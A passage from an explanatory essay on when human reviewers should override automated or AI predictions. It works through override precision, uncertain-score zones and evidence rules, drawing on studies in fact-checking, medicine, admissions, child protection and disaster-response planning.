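The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but four out of five overrides are right where the system errs 40% of the time, and only about one in nine is right where it errs 2% of the time. At a 2% error rate, correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a reviewer must be 49 times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one to be right half the time. Being right half the time is enough only if a false override does no more harm than a right one does good. If it does three times as much harm, the reviewer needs three times the ratio in the last column.

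### The running example, split by confidence

Suppose the system is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 cases, of which it gets 200 wrong, and unsure about the other 2,000, of which it gets 800 wrong. Suppose also that reviewers are equally skilled in both groups, overriding 30% of wrong predictions and 2.2% of correct ones.

| | Confident cases | Uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
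| System errors | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Right overrides | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| False overrides | 173 | 27 | 200 |
| Override precision | 26% | 90% | 60% |
| Net gain in correct answers | −113 | 213 | 100 |

Most of the false overrides come from the confident cases because most of the correct predictions are there. If the institution allows overrides only in the uncertain cases, precision rises from 60% to 90% and accuracy from 91% to 92.1%. Reviewers also look at fewer cases per override, 7.5 instead of 20.

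The restriction leaves in place 60 errors that reviewers would have corrected, but it also prevents 173 new errors. It is worthwhile if a correct override does as much good as a false one does harm, but not if the good is more than 2.9 times the harm.

The example depends on the system's scores being informative. If they are badly calibrated, many errors may be among the confident cases. With a ratio of 13.5, overriding confident predictions becomes worthwhile once the system is wrong about more than 6.9% of them. About 552 of the 1,000 errors would have to be among the confident cases to reach that threshold, so moderate miscalibration would reduce the benefit of the restriction without reversing it.

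The assumption of equal skill matters more. Suppose the reviewers made the same 300 right and 200 false overrides, but 150 of the right ones and only 50 of the false ones were on confident predictions. That would leave 150 right and 150 false overrides on uncertain cases, so restricting reviewers to those cases would keep accuracy at 90%, the same as with no overrides. Because the totals are the same in both versions, an institution can't tell whether a restriction would help unless it counts right and false overrides separately for confident and uncertain cases.

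Theory also gives a reason to doubt that a restriction is ever needed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that a reviewer who sees a calibrated score and combines it correctly with their own information is at least as accurate as the system at every score. Such a reviewer would override a confident prediction only on very strong evidence, so forbidding those overrides could only do harm. The case for restricting overrides to uncertain cases therefore depends on people giving confident scores too little weight.

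### Where to put the zone

Muric and Minton assume that scores are calibrated and that the reviewer never errs. Their rule sets two cutoffs and sends the cases between them to the reviewer. If the goal is accuracy and the system gives a case a probability *p* of being positive, it will be wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The reviewer would correct any error, so this is also the expected gain from reviewing the case. The gain is highest when *p* is 0.5, so an institution that can review only a fixed number of cases should choose those with *p* closest to 0.5.

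Many systems produce few uncertain cases. Muric and Minton found that their own software for matching records gave mostly scores near 0 or 1, and they built their simulations around that pattern. With scores like these, allowing overrides across a fairly wide range of middle scores may add little review work, but widening the range further means reviewing many cases that the system already gets right.

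If one kind of error costs more than the other, 0.5 is the wrong centre. Muric and Minton leave unequal costs to later work, but the answer follows from the break-even figures. Let *t* be the decision threshold that minimizes expected cost. A positive label on a case with a score *s* above *t* is wrong with odds (1 − *s*)/*s*. Clearing it breaks even at a precision of 1 − *t*, or odds of (1 − *t*)/*t*. A reviewer with likelihood ratio *L* therefore does more good than harm by clearing such cases when

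*L* > [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*t*/(1 − *t*)].

For a case below the threshold, the two odds swap places. The zone contains every score whose odds are within a factor of *L* of the threshold's odds. At the threshold, an override by a reviewer with no information (*L* = 1) leaves the expected cost unchanged, because both labels have the same expected cost there. The further a score is from the threshold, the more information the reviewer needs to justify an override.

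| Reviewer's likelihood ratio | Zone when the threshold is 0.5 | Zone when the threshold is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.010 to 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| 13.5 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.0015 to 0.22 |

The right-hand column applies to the insurer that treats a missed claim as 49 times as bad as a needless flag. If it copied a zone of 0.4 to 0.6 from a system with equal stakes, every claim in the zone would already be flagged, so reviewers could only clear claims. At a score of 0.5, a reviewer with a ratio of 6 would be right about 86% of the claims they cleared, well below the 98% the insurer needs. A reviewer who never erred would still be useful at that score, though only about half as useful as at 0.02. An insurer that assumed its reviewers were perfect could therefore mistake a harmful zone for a merely inefficient one.

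Overrides at the edges of the zone only break even before the cost of review is counted, so an institution that pays for reviewers should make the zone narrower than the table suggests. If reviewers are better at spotting needless flags than missed positives, or the reverse, each side of the threshold needs its own ratio.

### Rules that allow for the reviewer's errors

Learning-to-defer methods train a model to choose between predicting and passing the case to a person, taking the person's errors into account. They aim to pass on the cases where the person is likely to do better than the system, which are not always the cases where the system is least sure. Passing on a kind of case that people find as hard as the system does doesn't improve accuracy.

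Agarwal and colleagues choose which cases people should decide by measuring how accurate people are at each score when they can see it, and comparing that with the system's accuracy at the same score. People should decide where they are more accurate, and the system should decide everywhere else. The measured accuracy already reflects people's biases and any tendency to make less effort when the system's prediction looks certain, so the designer doesn't need to model how people think.

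In one experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each statement and earned more for accurate answers. They could search the web, which the model could not. When the AI's probability was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI.

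These edges also show how well participants could tell the AI's errors from its correct answers. At an edge, people and the AI are equally accurate, so correct and false overrides are equal in number, and the participants' likelihood ratio must equal the odds that the AI is right. That ratio is 2.0 at the lower edge and 2.2 at the upper one. For a ratio of 2, the formula for a threshold of 0.5 gives almost the same zone, from 0.33 to 0.67.

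Participants gave confident AI scores too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI scored it 0.5, although Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly.

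### Whether people do better where the system is unsure

*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) reports an early experiment with discouraging results. The researchers collected 1,640 short descriptions of people's plans for the coming week, some true and some invented. They trained a classifier on 80% of them and had online participants judge 325 of the rest. One group saw a slider set to the classifier's probability and could move it anywhere. The researchers averaged about three people's ratings for each description and compared the resulting label with the classifier's.

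| | People kept the label | People overruled it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier correct | 101 | 114 |
| Classifier wrong | 44 | 51 |

The classifier alone was right 69% of the time. After human overrides, accuracy was 49% on these counts, or 51% according to the paper's own summary, both at chance level. People overruled 54% of the wrong labels and 53% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.0. The precision of their overrides was 31%, the same as the classifier's error rate, as the formula predicts for a reviewer with no information. People tended to believe what they read, and with full control of the slider they detected only 25% of the lies, while the classifier detected 76%.

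A second group could move the slider by at most 10 points. A change that small can alter the label only when the classifier's score is near the cutoff, so the limit worked much like an uncertain zone. The paper's table for this group lists 23 right and 28 false overrides, but the percentages beneath those counts are in the opposite order, which would make the adjustments helpful. The counts must be correct, because they give an accuracy of 67% for the group and 69% for the classifier, matching the figures elsewhere in the paper. The limit therefore reduced the net loss from 63 correct answers to 5.

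People did not improve accuracy on the most uncertain cases either. Among the 101 descriptions with scores between 0.45 and 0.55, the classifier was right 56% of the time and people who could overrule it were right 49% of the time. In the narrowest band, 0.48 to 0.52, people were right 60% of the time and the classifier 50%, but with only 27 descriptions this difference means little. Restricting overrides to uncertain cases limits the damage that uninformed reviewers do, mostly because the system is already less accurate on those cases, but it does not give reviewers the information they lack.

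Reviewers with some information can improve on a system that is better than they are overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker and paid human raters, all with access to web search, decided whether each sentence was accurate. The AI fact-checker answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common one. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority vote replaced the AI's answer.

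| | AI alone | Human majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 280 low-confidence sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The combination was right 89.3% of the time, a gain of about 30 correct answers, even though people were seven points less accurate than the AI overall. On the other 1,638 sentences, the published figures imply that the AI was about 92% accurate and people about 82%, so replacing the AI's answers there would have lost far more correct answers than the 30 gained.

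The human raters also found the low-confidence sentences harder, so the assumption of equal skill was wrong here. The restriction worked because their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. In a later round, individual raters working without AI help disagreed with about 62% of the AI's wrong answers on these sentences and 29% of its correct ones, a ratio of about 2.1. With an AI that is right 60.5% of the time, a ratio above 1.5 is enough.

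Agarwal and colleagues tested their zone on a new set of participants and found a gain of similar size. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's probability and decided only the statements between 0.33 and 0.69, 73.3% under full automation, and 72.3% when people saw the AI's probability and decided every statement. Participants who saw no AI score were slightly more accurate on statements where the AI was confident than on those where it was not, so here too people and the AI had trouble with some of the same statements.

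Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between these results. The fact-checkers could look things up, whereas the people judging descriptions of plans had only a short text and, as Kleinberg and Verschuere note, could not know what was unusual for its author. But people also differ in how well they do the two tasks. Unaided judges of deception performed at chance, while individual raters in the Google DeepMind study were right 75% of the time. Before adopting an uncertain zone, an institution should ask what its reviewers can find out about an uncertain case that the system could not. If they can find out nothing more, it would do better to let the predictions stand.

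### How reviewers respond to the system's uncertainty

Estimates of the benefit of an uncertain zone often combine decisions that people and the system made separately. Jain and colleagues calculated their 89.3% this way. The method assumes that people decide a case the same way whether or not they know the system was unsure about it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of an AI's predictions, and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each prediction the researchers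 withheld. The table covers only decisions where the researchers would withhold the AI's prediction, and nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients needing a treatment who did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients not needing a treatment who got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was still seven points lower than without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level, while missed treatment stayed 11 points higher. Clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message before continuing, so failure to read it is unlikely to explain the increase. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction for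 a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, or that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking at the correct diagnoses, which no real system could do. The experiment measures how people react when a system abstains, but cannot show how well a zone based on the system's own confidence would work. It still gives a hospital reason to measure reviewers' errors with the exact message they will see, and to measure the two kinds of error separately. In this illness, missing a needed treatment may be the more harmful error.

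A rule can also leave the system's provisional label on the screen, which creates the opposite risk, that reviewers will follow it. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of helping raters with low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Showing only the search results and the passages the AI had selected raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

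When the researchers repeated this version with enough raters to take majority votes, the combined human and AI answers reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Reviewers' skill can therefore change enough within one project that an earlier choice of zone or display becomes out of date.

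In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, what people saw when judging statements in the uncertain zone hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy was 74.7% when the zone had slightly different boundaries and people saw no AI score for individual statements, a difference of 0.2 points that was not statistically significant. Almost all the benefit came from choosing which statements people should judge.

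Experts doing their ordinary work may be less easily swayed by a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and randomized which model's 1-to-10 score admissions officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

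The result does not rule out a meaningful effect. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Admissions also have no correct answer to check against, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers' independence led to better decisions. The scores only guided officers' attention, and officers might have responded differently if the scores had set a default decision.

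The models disagreed most in the middle of the scale, where an uncertain zone would usually lie. Two equally good models could therefore place the same applicant on opposite sides of the zone's edge, so whether the applicant could ask a person to reconsider would depend on which model the institution used. An institution can reduce this arbitrariness by averaging several models, or by including in the zone any case on which they disagree.

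### Choosing the zone from past cases

Institutions usually choose the edges of a zone by trying several on past cases and keeping the best. That choice tends to look better than it is, because some of its advantage is luck. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cutoff of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. However, a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement did not depend on the exact cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing their zone before recruiting new participants, and their prediction of 75.1% was close to the 74.9% they observed.

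The gain disappeared in one study of AI systems that plan work for disaster response. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write many candidate plans for each of 183 tasks. The models could choose from 26 software tools for jobs such as mapping floods. The default answer was the plan that the model had produced most often. A second model, GPT-4o, acted as a verifier and could override the default. It read the task, the three most common plans and the tool specifications, but did not see how often each plan had been produced.

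The researchers repeated this for nine sets of candidates, which gave 1,647 decisions in all, and the vote was right in 1,141. Without restriction, the verifier corrected 90 wrong decisions and overturned 175 correct ones, a net loss of 85. More than half of the false overrides (98) came from decisions in which the leading plan was ahead of the next by at least half of all votes.

An uncertain zone should fix this pattern, so Chen and colleagues let the verifier override only when the vote was close. They measured closeness by the vote margin, which is the difference in votes between the two leading plans as a share of all valid votes. They tried a series of limits on this margin.

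| Largest margin at which the verifier could override | Right overrides | False overrides | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ties only) | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 24 | −2 |
| 0.15 | 31 | 27 | +4 |
| 0.20 | 37 | 34 | +3 |
| 0.30 | 53 | 51 | +2 |
| 0.40 | 66 | 63 | +3 |
| 0.50 | 76 | 88 | −12 |
| No limit | 90 | 175 | −85 |

Any limit of 0.40 or less removed nearly all the harm, but the best one gained only four correct decisions, a result that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.69). The nine sets came from three runs of the candidate-writing models, so the researchers then picked the best limit from two runs, tested it on the third, and repeated this for each run. Across the three tests, the verifier corrected 38 decisions and spoiled 39, a net loss of one. All three runs used the same 183 tasks, so the tests did not show how the limit would perform on new tasks.

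Close votes gave the verifier more errors to correct, but it also overturned a larger share of the correct decisions among them. It overturned 43% of the correct decisions it reviewed when the margin was below 0.10, compared with 25% when the margin was 0.50 or more.

Its bigger problem was finding the right replacement. When the models had produced at least two valid plans, it overrode 60% of the wrong decisions and 27% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. With two labels, that ratio would have been high enough to make a zone of close votes worthwhile. But only 90 of its 280 overrides of wrong decisions led to the correct plan. With a limit of 0.15, it changed 147 decisions, and 89 of those changes replaced one wrong plan with another.

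Often there was no correct plan to choose. The vote was wrong in 467 of the decisions with at least two valid plans, and a correct plan was among the three most common in only 181 of these. In tasks with many possible answers, a system's uncertainty can mean that none of the available answers is right. An override zone for such tasks should therefore let the reviewer reject all the candidates and ask for new ones.

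## Overriding a confident prediction

A rule that allows overrides only in the uncertain zone will sometimes make an institution act on a prediction that the reviewer knows is wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl described such a case in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and again in his 1957 article "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" In the article, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would override the prediction despite the high probability.

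### What makes a broken leg a good reason

The argument depends on three properties of the broken leg. First, the equation took no account of it, because broken legs are so rare that the sociologist's data contained none. Second, it makes the outcome nearly certain. The sociologist has no records of injured professors deciding whether to see a film, but knows that such an injury keeps people from most activities that require moving about. Third, the sociologist can tell it apart from a fact that is merely striking, such as the professor's remark at lunch about being tired.

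The two facts differ in degree. To justify overriding a 90% prediction that the professor will go out, when the two possible errors are equally serious, a new fact must be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. Suppose a newly broken leg is 100 times as common among those who stay at home. The chance that the professor stays in then rises from 10% to about 92%. If tiredness is three times as common among them, the chance rises only to 25%, so a reviewer who overrides because the professor is tired will be wrong three times out of four.

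### People find too many broken legs

In a 1989 article in *Science*, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl argued that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. Every case has some feature that no formula records, so a reviewer who looks for a reason to override can usually find one.

There is little direct evidence for this, but it is fairly consistent. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, review the few experiments in which people saw a formula's prediction and could try to improve on it, and the formula alone did better. In one experiment, participants picked the winners of a baseball award after learning that a simple rule, choosing the player whose team finished higher, was right 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have given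 14 correct answers, but participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of a similar result. Fourteen counselors interviewed 543 college students and then forecast their first-year grades. Counselors who knew the formula's forecast tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was borderline significant. Poor forecasters did as well as good ones once they could use the formula, so it helped them, even if copying it would have helped them more.

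A much larger body of research compares formulas with people who judge cases for themselves. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, people were in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, people had all the formula's information and more, so extra information evidently isn't enough to make people more accurate overall.

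However, these totals provide little evidence about broken legs. Someone who followed the formula in 199 cases out of 200 and made one correct exception would raise accuracy by half a percentage point. Grove and Meehl treat any difference smaller than, for example, 50% against 60% as a tie.

Dawes once tested supposed exceptions more directly, while helping to select psychology graduate students at Oregon. The department planned to reject applicants below a cutoff based on grades and test scores. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly included some below it who had strengths that the numbers did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough for any chance of admission. For every applicant below the cutoff with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The trial measured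 the committee's opinion, not how the students would have performed, but it shows that a fact that impresses a reviewer who sees one file can seem less important when the reviewer compares that file with others.

The 1989 article also conjectured that people might do better than a formula if they overrode it more sparingly. One way to limit overrides is to require reviewers to name a fact that somebody else can check. A study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, suggests that such facts can be more useful than a reviewer's overall verdict, because reviewers may combine the facts badly. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy on nine features and also judged its overall severity. As Dawes and colleagues recount, the overall judgments had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings had some success in predicting survival.

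### Applying the rule to hard cases

Under such a rule, a manager can check whether another person can confirm the fact, whether the system already used it, and whether it would reverse the prediction in most similar cases. Some facts pass one check but fail another.

Suppose a clerk enters a loan applicant's yearly income as $4,000 when the payslip says $40,000, and the system confidently predicts default. Anyone can confirm the error from the payslip, but that doesn't show that the applicant will repay. The reviewer should correct the entry and run the system again. If the new score still predicts default, the typing error gives no reason to override. An override makes sense as a stopgap when nobody can rerun the system in time and the correction is large enough to change the result.

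Suppose a judge wants to override a prediction that a defendant will appear for trial, because the file shows three missed court dates. The fact is accurate and relevant, but the system already used it to compute the score, so overriding on that ground counts the missed dates twice. A score can also reflect a fact indirectly. A credit model that uses income and late payments may capture most of the risk associated with a recent job loss, even if employment is not an input. An analyst can check for this by comparing the outcomes of past cases that had the same score, with and without the fact. If the outcomes are equally common in both groups, the fact doesn't improve on the score's prediction.

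Experts' intuition about recorded information gives little reason to make an exception here. Researchers have divided expert judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can predict, a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition, and random variation. According to Dawes and colleagues, only the first part is related to the outcome.

If a fact missing from the system keeps justifying overrides, the institution should add it. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed such judgments in predicting whether patients would leave the hospital alive.

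An experienced social worker may hear something worrying in a caller's voice and be unable to say what it was. The rule does not allow an override based on such a hunch, and sometimes that will be a mistake. But hunches have a poor record in at least one setting where officials rely on them. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners' prospects and risk of future crime, and none of these ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what happened in the year after release. Their ratings of how prone a prisoner was to assault correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of any new crimes, but a simple record of past heroin use correlated at 0.45.

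The social worker can try to back the hunch with evidence, for instance by calling the child's school. If that fails, nobody can judge whether this hunch is sound, but an institution can still find out whether its reviewers' judgments, taken together, contain information the system lacks.

### A test for private information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that requires past cases with the system's inputs, the expert's forecast and the outcome. Experts do not have to explain their reasoning.

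1. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors on the paired cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two forecasts and leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find the share of shuffled data sets with fewer errors than the original. A coin toss settles each tie.

This share is in effect the p-value, the probability that experts with no private information would do this well by luck. Imagine two patients who look identical to the system. A doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first turns out to need hospital care. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the recorded inputs, the opposite decisions would have been equally likely, so swapping the decisions in such pairs should remove errors about as often as it adds them. If swaps across many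 pairs mostly add errors, the doctor must be using other information. The test looks for evidence against the hypothesis *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that once the inputs *X* are known, the forecast *Ŷ* gives no further information about the outcome *Y*.

Imperfect matches weaken the test, because an expert may treat two patients differently on account of a small recorded difference. With *L* pairs and *K* shuffles, the probability of a false positive at significance level α is at most

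α + [1 − (1 − ε)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1).

Here ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from being equally likely to have its two forecasts in either order. It is zero when the inputs in every pair are identical. Adding pairs makes the test more sensitive but forces the analyst to accept worse matches.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure, rates such patients' risk from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to the hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome by this definition.

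| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Accuracy | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes | Other patients correctly sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The test suggests that the doctors had useful information that the score leaves out, though a hospital judging by accuracy might decide to follow the score and ignore them. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44. The doctors had 42 of these pairs the right way round and 2 the wrong way, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The missing information may have included whether a patient took blood thinners.

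The result does not depend on how the hospital weighs the two kinds of error, because any swap that matters either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each. But it requires enough data. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.06, so a negative result from a small sample is weak evidence that reviewers have nothing to add.

### Why private information is not enough

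A positive result shows that the doctors knew something the nine inputs did not contain. A system with more inputs might capture the same information. The test also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, but an admission could lead to a procedure that the patient would not otherwise have had. This problem is smaller in these hospitals because a digestive specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent procedures.

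The running example shows a more serious limitation for an override policy. Reviewers made 60 right overrides and 173 false ones among the 8,000 confident cases. Suppose all 8,000 look the same to the system, so that any two can form a pair. Random pairing would give 4,000 pairs, about 195 of which would contain one wrong prediction and one correct one. Reviewers would have overridden only the wrong prediction in about 57 of those 195 pairs, and only the correct one in about 3.

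The test would therefore give overwhelming evidence of expertise, even though the same overrides lose the institution 113 correct answers. This is because the test compares equal numbers of wrong and correct predictions, while correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 39 to 1 among all the confident cases. An institution that gets a positive result still has to measure override precision before it lets reviewers override confident predictions.

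Identical pairs are also hard to find when the input is something like an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace the pairs with groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart. Within such a group, the covariance between any of these algorithms' predictions and the outcome is at most a small number α, so the algorithms say almost nothing about which cases will turn out which way. If human forecasts do vary with the outcome there, people are adding information. The method then predicts the outcome from the human forecast with a simple regression inside each group. Compared with any algorithm in the class, this lowers the average squared error by at least

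4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α.

If human forecasts are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the regression gives them no weight there.

The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms and three radiologists to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. A majority vote of five other radiologists supplied the correct answers. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good overall. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for 148 patients, and the radiologists could partly tell which of them had one. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 did and 42 did not. Treating each radiologist's "no" as an override of the algorithms gives the following counts.

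| | Right overrides | False overrides | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

If these opinions had overridden the predictions, the first radiologist would have gained one correct answer, the second would have lost nine, and the third would have gained one. If missing a collapsed lung is appreciably worse than a false alarm, all three would have done net harm. Their opinions were still useful. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the probability of one fell from 72% to 49%, which is a good reason to examine the patient again but not to send them home. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so Alur and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what a doctor could add. However, the three radiologists' agreement with the five who set the correct answers may partly reflect shared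 habits.

The algorithms were unanimous about these 148 patients and wrong about 28% of them, so agreement between models does not guarantee a low error rate. An extreme score does not guarantee one either. In the same paper, a model predicted from photographs whether teams had solved an escape-room puzzle. It gave every test photograph a score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and was right 72.2% of the time. The best group of human judges was right 67.3% of the time, but people's predictions added information at every level of the model's score.

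### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

A fault that corrupts the inputs can also make many confident predictions wrong at once. This happened at the child-protection hotline discussed earlier, where staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using public records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labeled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low.

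*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff paid attention to the tool but did not always follow the displayed label. They investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory before the tool arrived, and 71% of such reports afterward.

| Reports displayed as mandatory | Staff investigated | Staff declined |
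|---|---|---|
| All of them | 66% | 34% |
| Those labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% | 43% |

Staff were modestly more likely to decline a report when its label was wrong, but they still followed most of the wrong labels. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed support these choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

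Staff needed approval only to decline a mandatory case, which may explain some of the difference between the two directions. They still declined a third of these cases. Because declining any displayed mandatory case required approval, the study cannot show whether approval improved these overrides. Staff may also have declined a report for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a recent investigation of the same family. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction.

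The study suggests it mattered that staff could listen to the call and look up the original records, which still had the correct entries. The staff had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. They could find a missing entry, and a supervisor could confirm it. New staff who have only worked with the score might not think to look for one.

### A rule in two parts

An institution can allow for exceptions like the broken leg without letting reviewers second-guess every prediction. Reviewers may use their own judgment when a prediction falls in the uncertain zone. To override a confident prediction, they must name a fact that the system lacked or had wrong, that another person can check, and that would reverse the prediction in most similar cases. A reviewer who has only a hunch may look for such a fact, but the prediction stands until they find one.

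In the running example, free overrides in the uncertain zone alone bring accuracy to 92.1%. The second part of the rule raises accuracy further only if its evidence requirement lets through correct overrides of confident predictions at more than 2.9 times the rate of incorrect ones. Suppose it lets through 30 of the 60 correct overrides and 17 of the 173 incorrect ones. The net gain is 13 correct answers, which brings accuracy to about 92.3%.

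That is a small benefit for reviewing 8,000 cases, and the institution does not have to review them all. In Meehl's story, the doctor reported the broken leg without anyone asking. A bank can likewise let applicants submit a corrected payslip and leave the other confident predictions alone.

The second part is worth much more when something goes wrong with the system. A fault like the hotline's might raise the number of errors among the confident cases from 200 to 800. If reviewers checked all the confident cases and caught errors at the same rate as before, they would make about 120 correct overrides and 16 false ones. A rule that banned overrides outside the uncertain zone would leave all 800 errors uncorrected.

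## How institutions write and limit override rules

The two-part rule defines which predictions staff may override and what evidence they need. Most institutions add other controls, such as a form for recording reasons, a second person's approval or a cap on overrides. Some of these controls raise precision, while others only reduce the number of overrides.

### What each control does to precision

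The table applies several controls to the 500 overrides in the running example. Of these, 300 are based on a document the system lacked and are right 80% of the time, and 200 are based on a general impression and are right 30% of the time. The other effects in the table are also invented.

| Control | Right | False | Precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 60% | 100 |
| Only overrides based on a document | 240 | 60 | 80% | 180 |
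| The same, but reviewers relabel half of their impressions as documents | 270 | 130 | 68% | 140 |
| Second approver who passes 90% of right overrides and 45% of false ones | 270 | 90 | 75% | 180 |
| Second approver who passes 80% of both | 240 | 160 | 60% | 80 |
| Only the more precise half of the reviewers may override | 195 | 55 | 78% | 140 |
| Cap of 250, first come, first served | 150 | 100 | 60% | 50 |
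| Cap of 250, and reviewers give up the overrides they are least sure of | 190 | 60 | 76% | 130 |

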